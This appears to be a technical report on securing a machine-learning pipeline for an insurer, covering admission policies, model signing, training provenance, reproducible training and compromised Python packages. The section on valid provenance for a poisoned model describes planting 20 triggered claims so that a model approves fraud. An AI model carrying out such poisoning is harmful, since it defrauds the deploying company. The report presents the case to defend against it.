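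This can also happen without an attacker. If a colleague rebuilds the server and reuses the tag, some nodes may run the old build and others the new one. A pod that starts on a new node months later downloads whatever the tag points to then.

A digest prevents this because it depends on the image's contents. Kyverno and policy-controller replace the tag with a digest at admission, so the node can download only the version that the controller checked. Kyverno does this by default. According to Kyverno, the replacement also ensures that the deployed version is the one a vulnerability scanner examined. If the insurer turns the replacement off, verifyDigest can still reject requests that contain only a tag.

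Model hubs have the same problem. A server that requests the "main" branch of a model repository gets the newest files, even if the insurer tested older ones, so the insurer should specify an exact revision and compare the files' digests with those of the files it tested.

### Weights downloaded after admission

Weights are often too large to put into the server's image. The claims-server image might contain only the inference program, with an argument that tells it to download version 7 of the weights from a storage bucket. The admission controller verifies the image but treats the argument only as text. If an intruder replaces the weights in the bucket, the image's signature remains valid and the server loads the wrong model.

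The next pod request may not reveal the change, because the image and the argument are still the same. If the server crashes and Kubernetes restarts the container inside the same pod, the controller has no new request to check. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), the abstract of a DevConf.CZ talk, says that companies sign and verify container images but almost never their models, and that clusters accept the weights without checking them.

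The insurer could package the weights as an artifact in its container registry and have the pod mount them as a volume (a directory that Kubernetes attaches to a container). The pod description then contains the model's digest, which the admission controller can check just as it checks the server image. The node compares the downloaded contents with the digest. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test cluster that works this way and accepts models only by digest and from one internal registry. Kyverno treats containers and volumes as separate lists, so the sample policy above, which examines only images.containers, would not check the model. The insurer would need a second expression for images.volumes.

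Another option is to verify the files just before the server starts. Sigstore's model validation operator, an add-on for Kubernetes, intercepts the creation of a pod and inserts an init container that mounts the model and verifies its OpenSSF signature against the expected identity. The main containers can't run until the init container finishes successfully, so the server doesn't start if verification fails. This check works with weights on ordinary storage and has no 30-second limit, although a large model delays startup.

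The operator acts only on pods that have a particular label at creation, so an engineer who forgets the label gets a working server with unchecked weights. A Kyverno policy could refuse model servers that lack it. The operator supports only one validation configuration per namespace, which is inconvenient for a team that runs several models from different publishers. Sigstore describes the operator as alpha software and plans to move verification into policy-controller, so that the cluster can refuse a model before admitting the pod. Another pod with write access to the same storage could replace the weights after the init container finishes, so the insurer should make the storage read-only for everything except the release process.

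The program that loads the weights could also verify them. This leaves the least time for someone to swap the weights between the check and loading, and the check runs again whenever a container restarts. But each inference program needs its own implementation, and the admission controller cannot directly confirm that the check took place. It can verify that the signed server image contains the verification code and that the pod's arguments do not disable it.

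For the insurer, the registry artifact is probably the best choice, since the same admission check then covers both the model and the server. The loader's check is worth adding where a restart could pick up changed files. In every case the insurer also needs to block the server's access to other download locations. A policy can verify the weights that a pod declares, but a server with an open internet connection may load others.

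### A signed model that the cluster refused

Mikhalev's test cluster also checks a model's properties. On 3 November 2026, he reported that it had refused a model signed with the key it trusts, because the model's licence was GPL-3.0-only and the site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT. The licence was listed in the model's AI bill of materials, a list of its components and their properties in CycloneDX format. The cluster has no internet connection, so the images and their signatures enter it in a single signed file.

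His Kyverno policy makes four checks on each model. The model must be referenced by digest from the internal registry and carry the operator's signature. It must also have a bill of materials signed with the same key, and that bill must declare an allowed licence. The licence rule verifies the bill's attestation before reading its contents, so if the bill is missing, the policy refuses the model with a specific message instead of returning a technical error.

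Mikhalev tests this with seven pods, one the cluster should admit and six it should refuse. The bad ones include an unsigned model, a model signed by a stranger and a model without a bill of materials. A refusal counts only if it comes from the rule the pod was designed to violate. In a run on 18 October, the cluster admitted the good model and refused these three for the expected reasons.

The published expressions have two gaps, though other parts of Mikhalev's system may cover them. They require every model volume to pass, but a pod with no model volumes meets this condition automatically. Such a pod could download its weights after admission, and only the cluster's lack of internet access would stop it. Mikhalev discloses that the cluster had an outbound route through DNS until 20 October.

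The licence rule also requires only one model component in the bill of materials to have an allowed licence, so a model that combines an MIT-licensed adapter with a GPL-licensed base could pass. The insurer could prevent this by requiring an allowed licence for every model component and refusing a bill that lists no model components.

This is one practitioner's report on his own test system. It shows that current tools can enforce such a rule, but a signed bill of materials can still be wrong. If the person who prepares it enters "MIT" for a GPL model, the cluster will admit the model. Mikhalev's system also uses the same key for models and bills of materials, so an intruder with that key could forge both.

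Other tools produce bills of materials for models already running. Google Cloud describes one, k8s-aibom, which distinguishes what engineers declared from what the software inferred. That distinction would matter at an admission gate, because an inferred licence is weaker evidence for admitting a model than one the publisher declared and signed.

### Allow, quarantine or block

An admission controller either accepts or rejects a request, but some models should be reviewed further before a decision. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate with three outcomes: allow, quarantine and block. The gate would stand in front of each trusted environment, including training and fine-tuning, and record every decision.

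The admission gate uses signed claims about how a model was trained, such as the dataset version and training code, and about how to use it safely, such as its file format and the permissions it needs. The gate checks the format, verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the files for malicious code. If a company already has tools that monitor running software, the gate can use their findings too.

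In the paper's example, a team downloads a model and tokenizer from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its format can execute code during loading. The gate scans the files and quarantines them because the evidence is insufficient. Its record lists the missing evidence and steps that would help, such as converting the model to a safe format. The team may also load the model in an isolated environment and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an unexpected network connection. If they detect any, the gate blocks the model.

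Quarantine is compatible with failing closed as long as nothing in a trusted environment can load a quarantined model, which in practice means keeping it in a separate registry or storage area that production servers cannot read. The boundary between quarantine and block is less clear. The model in the example has a format that the policy can forbid, which looks like a failed check rather than just missing evidence, yet the gate only quarantines it. The insurer would have to settle such cases in advance, or its staff will make up the rules as they work through the queue.

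The proposal is a four-page position paper and reports no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on malicious packages, harmful models from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. They also plan to count false positives on harmless models and measure the work for human reviewers. These measures are just as important, because a gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage. They acknowledge that static scanning can't reliably detect subtle backdoors.

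### Emergency exceptions

Suppose version 7 of an insurer's claims model starts approving fraudulent claims. The insurer has a corrected version 8, but its signing service is down, so the admission controller rejects the new model. The insurer can wait for the service to recover, or it can admit version 8 without a signature. If it has no procedure for admitting an unsigned model, someone may disable the admission controller entirely.

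Gatekeeper's emergency procedure is to delete its webhook configuration. This is useful if a cluster loses all its machines, because Gatekeeper goes down with them. Under Fail, the API server then can't add a new machine, because Gatekeeper has to approve the request and can't start without a machine. Deleting the configuration removes the need for that approval, and is always possible because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to webhook configurations through webhooks. But it also removes the checks for every workload in the cluster, which is far more than the insurer needs for one model. Some clusters also have software that automatically restores deleted configurations, which can interfere with the recovery.

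A namespace exemption is narrower but still covers everything in the namespace. In Gatekeeper, an operator exempts a namespace by adding a label to it. Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* notes that audits still examine the exempt resources, so violations remain visible.

Kyverno has a more precise mechanism, the PolicyException, which can exempt one workload from one rule. The insurer could exempt only the version 8 deployment from the signature rule, leaving its licence rule in force, and have a colleague compare the model's digest with the record from training. Kyverno disables exceptions by default, and ControlPlane and CNCF recommend accepting them from only one tightly controlled namespace. This restriction guards against vulnerabilities such as CVE-2024-48921, which let a user who could create exceptions in any namespace bypass cluster-wide policies in other users' namespaces.

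ControlPlane and CNCF advise that only the platform team should be able to create exceptions, after a documented review. The team requesting an exception should show that it owns the workload. At the insurer, the on-call engineer could make the request and a member of the platform team could approve it. Both should be reachable on a Saturday night, or people will look for a way around the procedure.

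Every exception should also have an expiry date, because exceptions that teams create during incidents often outlast the reason for them. Kyverno can delete objects on a schedule, so the insurer could have it remove each exception after 24 hours. The insurer should restrict who may write these schedules, since they can also delete workloads and policies. Deleting the exception does not stop the unsigned model, because the admission check has already taken place. The ticket for the exception therefore needs a second deadline for signing version 8 and redeploying it through the normal gate.

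When an exception applies, Kyverno's reports show "skip" instead of "fail", and an option can change this to "pass". A new exception can also make earlier violations disappear from the reports after the next scan, although the workload hasn't changed. The insurer should therefore keep its main record in the API server's audit log, which can capture who created, edited or deleted an exception. Any such change should alert someone other than the person who approved the exception. The same log should cover changes to webhook configurations and namespace labels, because either can switch off the signature check without an exception.

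## Atlas: recording and checking how a model was trained

The insurer's cluster now admits only models its release workflow has signed. Suppose an engineer starts that workflow with dataset snapshot 13 instead of snapshot 31. The workflow trains a model on the old data and signs it, so the cluster admits it. The signature is correct because it covers only the finished files, not how they were made. A provenance check would catch the mistake. It compares the recorded source, builder, inputs and settings with values the insurer approved beforehand, and refuses the model if they differ.

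### Comparing the record with what policy expects

The record is usually an in-toto statement. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, it has four fields: the statement type, the subject with its digest, the predicate type, and the predicate. The predicate type identifies the format of the claim, so that a verifier doesn't read a test report as a training record. The in-toto Go library has separate errors for a missing subject, digest, predicate type and predicate, and a fail-closed gate should treat each of these errors as missing evidence.

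For provenance, the predicate usually follows SLSA's format. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification recommends comparing at least four fields with expected values. For the mistaken run, they might look like this:

| Field | Insurer's record | Expected value | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Training service, cluster T | Training service, cluster T | The right code ran on an unintended platform |
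| Source repository | claims-training | claims-training | The code came from an unofficial copy |
| Build type | Fine-tuning, format 2 | Fine-tuning, format 2 | The verifier would misread the parameters |
| External parameters | Snapshot 13, base model B | Snapshot 31, base model B | Someone changed how the run behaves |

The gate refuses the model because of the last row. Whoever starts the run chooses the external parameters, and the training service accurately records even a bad choice. A verifier therefore has to compare the parameters with expected values rather than trust them because the record is signed, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* points out. The handbook also advises recording the exact revision that the builder fetched, since a branch or tag can move. For the same reason, the insurer should record the dataset's digest as well as the name "snapshot 31".

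SLSA recommends rejecting parameters that the verifier doesn't recognize. If an intruder starts a run with an additional parameter called extra_data, a gate that compares only the parameters it knows would miss it. A parameter that the record omits is harder to detect. A release candidate for version 1.0 of SLSA required a complete list of external parameters only at level 3, the highest build level, and accepted a best effort at lower levels. A training service at a lower level could therefore read a file path from an environment variable without recording it.

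The levels rate how hard the record is to forge. The build track in SLSA 1.2, the current version, has four levels, which SLSA's *Build* overview describes as follows.

| Level | Requirement | What it takes to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | There may be no record |
| 1 | The build platform generates provenance, which may be incomplete or unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, though it may be easy |
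| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers |

At level 1, the insurer would catch the engineer who typed 13 for 31. At level 2, an engineer who can edit the training script may still be able to read the service's signing key from inside the run and sign a false record. Level 3 prevents this, but according to SLSA it usually requires significant changes to the build platform.

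SLSA's levels barely cover training data. Version 1.2 also has a track for source code, and a working draft described in SLSA's *What's new* adds tracks for the build environment and third-party dependencies. The dependencies track probably comes closest to covering a dataset bought from a supplier, but it isn't part of the standard yet.

### What Atlas observes and records

A model often passes through several organizations before anyone deploys it. One may clean the data, another rent out the training machines and a third host the result. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) present Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs that records each of these steps and links the records. They assume that the training provider, the model hub and even the model's producer may be dishonest, but that the hardware, the verifiers and whoever runs the log can be trusted.

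For the insurer's claims model, it would work roughly like this:

1. A program called the attestation client runs beside the pipeline in its own container. During preprocessing it hashes the raw claims and the cleaned dataset, and records the operations that turned one into the other.
2. Before training starts, the client asks a verification service to check the dataset and the base model.
3. Training runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including the provider's own administrators. The processor measures the firmware and software inside it, which means that it computes their digests.
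4. During training, the client records the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the configuration and changes to the weights.
5. At the end, it combines the digests of all inputs and outputs with the information about the system, and signs the result with a key generated in the trusted environment.
6. It sends the signed record to a transparency log.

Evaluation and deployment can produce records in the same way. The prototype stores them in the format of C2PA, a standard that photographers and news organizations first used to show where an image came from.

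Each new record contains the digests of the records for its inputs. If r₁ is the preprocessing record, r_B the record of the base model and r₂ the training record, then in simplified form

r₂ = (H(dataset), H(base model), H(weights), settings, system state, H(r₁), H(r_B)).

If someone edits r₁ to hide a preprocessing step, its digest no longer matches the one in r₂. Changing r₂ as well would invalidate its signature. A verifier can therefore work backwards from the finished weights. It checks the signatures and compares the artifacts with known good digests, then examines the hardware's evidence about each step, and finally follows the chain as far back as its policy requires. If the insurer's policy stops at the base model, the verifier doesn't examine how the publisher trained that model.

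The log is an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor. It stores the records in an append-only Merkle tree, so a provider can't quietly replace a record after a problem comes to light. It also holds the list of known good digests, so an operator who enters the digest of a tampered base model approves that model for everyone who relies on the list.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent the ancestry of models, because both assume that an artifact has a single parent and comes from a repeatable process. The single-parent claim seems overstated, since provenance can list many dependencies and an Atlas record includes a digest for the record of every verified input. But they also want lineage to include policy decisions, which are missing from ordinary build records. If the insurer lowers its required test accuracy from 94% to 90%, a different checkpoint (a saved state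 of the model) may go into production even though the data, code and settings are unchanged. To record this change, the insurer would have to sign the threshold as part of the evaluation record.

### Two fine-tuned models, and no attacks

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes, and tested it on BERT, a 2018 language model that companies often fine-tune, and the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. They ran the reranker on Intel Xeon processors, with Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B as alternative base models.

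Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas in all test cases, and in the BERT pipeline most of the extra time went into generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, but caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. If these figures held for the insurer, a ten-hour fine-tuning run would take less than 48 minutes longer. That delay would be worth accepting, because nobody can reconstruct the record afterwards. The team calls its measurements preliminary and gives percentages without absolute times or the number of runs.

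The team argues for its security claims but didn't test whether Atlas would detect a poisoned dataset, a replaced checkpoint or tampering with a running pipeline. The prototype's verification service runs inside the attestation client's container, at the provider that the design treats as a possible attacker, so the insurer would need to run its own verifier elsewhere.

Atlas also doesn't yet fully attest GPUs and other accelerators, which do most of the computation in training. It protects data moving between the processor and the GPU, but leaves full attestation of accelerators to future work, along with training spread over several machines. An insurer that fine-tunes a small model on one server could get fairly good coverage from Atlas, but for a large model trained on hundreds of GPUs, it is still a design.

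### Why a mismatch proves nothing

Even a perfect record is a claim by whoever made it, and retraining can't confirm it, because training rarely gives the same weights twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1, but

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0,

because the format can't represent −99,999,999 and rounds it back to −100,000,000. A GPU splits long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, and different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. A framework's "deterministic mode" usually makes a run repeatable only on the same machine with the same software.

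This is the basis of the main objection to provenance for models, which Cesarano and Monperrus direct at SLSA and in-toto. Because even an honest rerun gives a different digest, the frameworks only shift the need for trust from the model to the attester. The insurer then has to ask whether anyone could have misused the training service on that day, rather than whether it has the right model.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose recomputing the repeatable steps, which is a partial answer. The insurer can have a second machine clean and tokenize snapshot 31 and compare the resulting digest with the one in the training record, but the training step still depends on the attester.

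For that step, a second team could rerun the training several times and check whether the approved model falls within the normal range. This would expose a provider that skipped half the training to save money, but it is much weaker against a backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears in one claim in 10,000, misjudging every such claim changes the overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, far less than two honest runs may differ. *Hawkeye* (2026) makes a similar point, that a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes within hardware differences that verifiers dismiss as "small enough".

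### Making training repeatable

The objection assumes that training can't be repeated exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) show in *OPEN-1B* that it can, though with drawbacks. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone repeat any training step and get exactly the same bits. This works on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors.

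To make the training run reproducible, Gensyn fixed the order of every sum, the order of the training examples and how machines combine their results. *Verde* (2025) had already introduced RepOps, the library used for the arithmetic. An auditor loads a published checkpoint and replays the work of all the GPUs one after another on a single device. The result has to match the published digest for that step. Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so an auditor checking step 12,345 would presumably start from step 12,300.

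The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100 GPUs. Standard PyTorch processed the data about five times as fast on the same cluster. That comparison excludes the time spent hashing the model's state after every step, which was about six seconds each time, or more than five days over the 80,957 steps. Gensyn reported these figures itself, and because RepOps is proprietary, auditors depend on the company's own software to check its model.

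Replaying the whole run on one device isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to share the steps between them. Suppose they replay a randomly chosen fraction f of the steps, and an attacker tampered with k steps. The chance that they miss all of the tampering is roughly

(1 − f)ᵏ.

Checking a tenth of the steps would miss a single altered step 90% of the time, and would miss all 20 of 20 altered steps about 12% of the time. Ruling out tampering requires checking every step.

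*Hawkeye* may make the slower arithmetic unnecessary. It uses an ordinary processor to reproduce the exact results of matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's GPUs, without changing the GPUs' software. The verifier needs to know only which GPU did the work. Matrix multiplication is the largest part of training, but a full replay also needs the same order of examples and the same communication between machines.

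Taking five times as long to train is probably prohibitive for frontier models, but it may not be for the insurer. If fine-tuning takes four hours, a repeatable version would take 20, and a second company could check the whole run. Non-reproducibility is therefore better understood as a result of developers usually choosing not to spend the extra time than as an inherent property of training.

### Hardware evidence and its limits

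Hardware attestation takes less computation than replaying the run. The processor signs a measurement of the software that started in the trusted environment, and the verifier checks that the measurement matches the approved training program. This makes it much harder for a cloud provider to swap the program. The insurer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Atlas does not cover physical attacks or side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like).

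*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such systems measure the environment only when it starts. If an attacker exploits a bug in PyTorch an hour into the run and replaces the weights, the signed measurement remains correct and doesn't reveal the change. Atlas monitors the pipeline during the run, but it hasn't been tested against attacks, so nobody knows what it would miss.

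EVOLVE checks a program as it runs. A modified compiler inserts a check before nearly every write to memory and before calls whose destination the program chooses while running. A small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware keeps a status value, which starts at 1 and becomes 0 if code outside the requested operation touches the output. The hardware then signs this value together with digests of the input and output. A gate can refuse any result whose status value is 0.

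Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Both kinds of model are tiny compared with a language model, and the tests covered only answering requests, not training. The difference suggests that the slowdown depends heavily on how often a program writes to memory, which training does constantly.

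### Proving a result without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation gave a stated result, without revealing the private data that went into it. In principle, such a proof could remove the need to trust the attester, but proving every training step is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, a fairly small image classifier. At that rate, 3,000 iterations would take about 31 days to prove.

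They avoid this by proving how the finished model performs. Suppose the insurer wants to buy a model from a supplier who keeps the weights secret. The two agree on a measure, such as the model's average error on insurance texts. The supplier commits to the weights by sending a short value that fixes them without revealing them. The insurer chooses the test texts only after receiving this value, so the supplier can't adjust the model to suit them. The supplier runs the model and sends back the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

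Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. These times come from benchmarks of a model's main operations on 512-token texts. Liang and colleagues prove the result for a copy of the weights rounded to integers. The proof can support a claim such as "this model scores at least this well", but it can't replace provenance because it contains nothing about the training data or the training program.

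*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove fine-tuning itself, for small adapters, in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. One pass over its dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take between 15 and 27 hours, which would be practical for the insurer. The claim needs independent confirmation, because the preprint describes its hardware only in general terms, such as "a single high-memory GPU", which makes the times hard for others to check.

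### Valid provenance for a poisoned model

Suppose the insurer buys 200,000 past claims from a data supplier. An employee there works with a fraudulent repair shop and adds 20 invented claims, or 0.01% of the total. Each mentions "inspection form R-19" and has the label "approve". The insurer saves the delivery as snapshot 31, approves its digest and trains version 7 on it, and the model learns to approve claims that mention the form.

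Every entry in the provenance is true. The dataset is the approved one, the code comes from the right repository, and the hardware confirms that the approved program ran. A second machine repeats the preprocessing and gets the same digest. The model still sorts 94% of the test claims correctly, because none of them mentions form R-19, and the gate admits it. Even an exact replay of the training would reproduce the backdoor, and a zero-knowledge proof of training would confirm that the insurer had used the poisoned data as declared.

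The outcome depends on where the 20 claims enter the pipeline:

| How the claims get in | What the provenance check finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier includes them in the delivery | Every value is as expected | Admit |
| Someone adds them to snapshot 31 after its approval | The dataset's digest differs | Refuse |
| An engineer adds them through an extra parameter | The parameter is not on the approved list | Refuse |
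| An intruder adds them in the training machine's memory | Every value is as expected | Admit |

Replaying the training exactly would expose the intruder in the last row, because the declared data would produce different weights. No check on the record or the computation helps with the first row, because the insurer approved the bad data itself. Attacks of this size are plausible. Cesarano and Monperrus cite one study in which contaminating 0.01% of the training data installed a backdoor, and another that put the cost of poisoning a web-scale dataset at $60. The first study used models trained by contrasting pairs of examples, so the share needed for a claims model could be higher or lower.

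The insurer has to examine the data before approving its digest. It could compare each delivery with the last one and look for phrases that nearly always come with the same label. It could also require a signed statement from a reviewer who doesn't work for the supplier, and have the gate refuse any model whose dataset lacks that statement. A reviewer may still miss 20 claims among 200,000.

Provenance records become more useful once someone discovers the fraud. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. The insurer, by contrast, could search its records for the digest of snapshot 31 and find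 version 7, its quantized copy and any later model fine-tuned from either. The search would miss a copy that an engineer had converted by hand without recording it.

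## Ultralytics and LiteLLM: two compromised releases

The insurer's pipeline also depends on outside software. Suppose it uses Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, to find damage in photographs of cars, and LiteLLM, a package that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models. Both come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry that Python's installers download from. Attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics there in December 2024 and of LiteLLM in March 2026, under the projects' real names. A provenance check would have refused some of these versions and admitted others, depending on how the attackers published them.

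### Four Ultralytics releases, two routes

Ultralytics publishes its package through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated builds. By late 2024 it used Trusted Publishing, in which a workflow authenticates to PyPI with a short-lived token, so the project needn't store a long-lived credential. Uploads made this way can carry an attestation that ties the package to the workflow and source code it came from.

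On 4 December, an outsider opened two draft pull requests to exploit a flaw in an Ultralytics workflow, according to Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining*. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports that Ultralytics had fixed the flaw in August, but a later change reintroduced it. The attacker used it to contaminate a cache of files that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. The release workflow then restored the cache and built a package that contained a cryptocurrency miner.

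According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December at 20:51 UTC and stayed up for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and stayed up for one hour. This was probably the release that Wiz describes as a "mitigation", which users may have installed because they thought it was safe. On 7 December, the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 without using GitHub Actions.

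PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators told the two routes apart. The attestations and Sigstore's public log showed that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come from the project's normal workflow, so investigators could rule out a stolen upload credential and focus on the source code and the build, which led them to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. The attacker had uploaded them with an API token, a stored credential that works from any computer. PyPI thinks the token, which nobody had revoked, may have been left over from before Ultralytics adopted Trusted Publishing.

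Two other accounts differ from PyPI's. Nesbitt writes that the workflow used a stored token for the first two versions, and *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) attributes all four releases to the workflow. PyPI is the better source here because it receives the uploads and holds the attestations.

### How LiteLLM lost its credentials

LiteLLM's credentials leaked through Trivy, a program its build pipeline ran to scan software for known vulnerabilities. Attackers had compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

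In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain what they believe happened next. The pipeline did not specify an exact version of Trivy, and it ran a compromised one. All its steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though a vulnerability scanner does not need them. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing and began signing its container images only after the attack.

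On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for the large cloud providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could run even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

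LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 79 minutes before anyone reported the malware, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only

40 × 1,700 = 68,000

downloads, even if every user had received a malicious version. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, or 46% of the normal rate. PyPI estimates from such figures that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs simply take the newest version. To find out whether it was affected, the insurer should search its logs from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, the wider period in LiteLLM's notice.

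The project's GitHub page could have misled anyone who looked at it that day. FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes that the owner's account closed the public issue as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

### Four controls in hindsight

Suppose the insurer had used one of four controls when these versions appeared. A lock file lists the exact version and digest of every package, and the installer refuses anything else. A signature rule accepts only packages with a valid signature. A provenance rule also requires the attestation to name the project's own repository and release workflow. A waiting period keeps out versions less than three days old.

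The verdicts below are reconstructed from the published accounts, not from tests, on the assumption that the insurer wrote its lock file before the attack.

| Control | Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, from the hijacked workflow | Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, uploaded with a token | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, uploaded with stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest in a lock file | Refuse: the file lists an older version | Refuse: the file lists an older version | Refuse: the file lists an older version |
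| Signature required | Admit: the attestations have valid signatures | Refuse: no attestation | Refuse: no signature from the project |
| Provenance from the expected workflow required | Admit: the project's real workflow built them | Refuse: no provenance | Refuse: no provenance |
| Three-day waiting period | Refuse: both were gone within about 12 hours | Refuse: the attack ended the same day | Refuse: PyPI quarantined them within three hours |

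Provenance reveals when an upload skipped the build system, but not when an attacker controls that system. Both happened to Ultralytics within a single week, each affecting two releases. Ultralytics' own workflow signed the first two, so requiring its signature, rather than accepting any valid one, would not have stopped them.

The refusals for LiteLLM are less useful than they look. The project had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing, so its genuine releases presumably lacked provenance too. To use LiteLLM, the insurer would have had to exempt it from the rule, and the exemption would have let in the malicious versions. Many projects are still in this position. Nesbitt found that only about 22% of the roughly 56,000 GitHub repositories that use the standard tool for publishing to PyPI had switched to Trusted Publishing by May 2026. Even when a project publishes provenance, somebody has to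 check it. In 2024, PyPI still anticipated future installers that would record the expected provenance and detect when it was missing.

LiteLLM's official container image specified the versions of its dependencies and was not affected, which is direct evidence for fixing versions in advance. But a lock file only protects against new releases until someone updates it. If an engineer at the insurer had updated Ultralytics on the evening of 4 December, the lock file would have recorded the digest of the malicious package and enforced it on every server. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed packages, doesn't produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without digests.

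A waiting period depends on somebody else finding the malware in time. Malware can still be found if everyone waits three days to install a package, because security researchers regularly scan new uploads to PyPI. When attackers from the same campaign compromised the Telnyx package three days after LiteLLM, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. The quarantine came after 3 hours and 42 minutes, so a waiting period of an hour or two would have been too short.

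Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools for updating dependencies, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. An attacker can exploit this if a project publishes a fix before it has cleaned its build system. Version 8.3.42 of Ultralytics looked like a fix but contained the same kind of malware. The insurer could let security updates skip the wait only after a colleague has confirmed what they fix and where they came from. Combining a lock file with a waiting period for changes to it would have covered all six releases, though it would have delayed some updates.

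### Malicious packages with valid provenance

The best-documented case of 2026 is the compromise of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages for building web applications. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, JavaScript's counterpart to PyPI. This took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware spread by itself to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

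The attack began much like the one on Ultralytics. Code from an outsider's pull request contaminated a build cache, which the release workflow later restored. The malicious code took the workflow's short-lived GitHub identity token and used it to publish the packages and obtain signed attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) confirms that the attestations were valid and named the correct builder, repository, workflow and branch. A gate that checked all four values against its policy would have admitted every malicious version. Trusted Publishing had removed the kind of long-lived credential that was stolen from LiteLLM, but it couldn't prevent publication by malicious code already running inside the workflow.

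Several reports, including one by Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity, the company that detected the attack, said that the packages had provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, which requires isolated builds. SLSA disagrees, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that a platform that met Level 3 would have stopped the contaminated cache from reaching the release. Its specification explicitly forbids one build from adding false entries to another's cache, though SLSA has some interest in defending its highest level. A valid attestation doesn't prove that the builder is isolated, so the insurer would need its own list of builders that it has confirmed meet Level 3.

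Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because the attacker's code had broken the project's tests, a sign of the attack that was visible outside the attestations. The malicious code published the packages even though the normal publishing step never ran. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. The SLSA project believes an alert for packages published during failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

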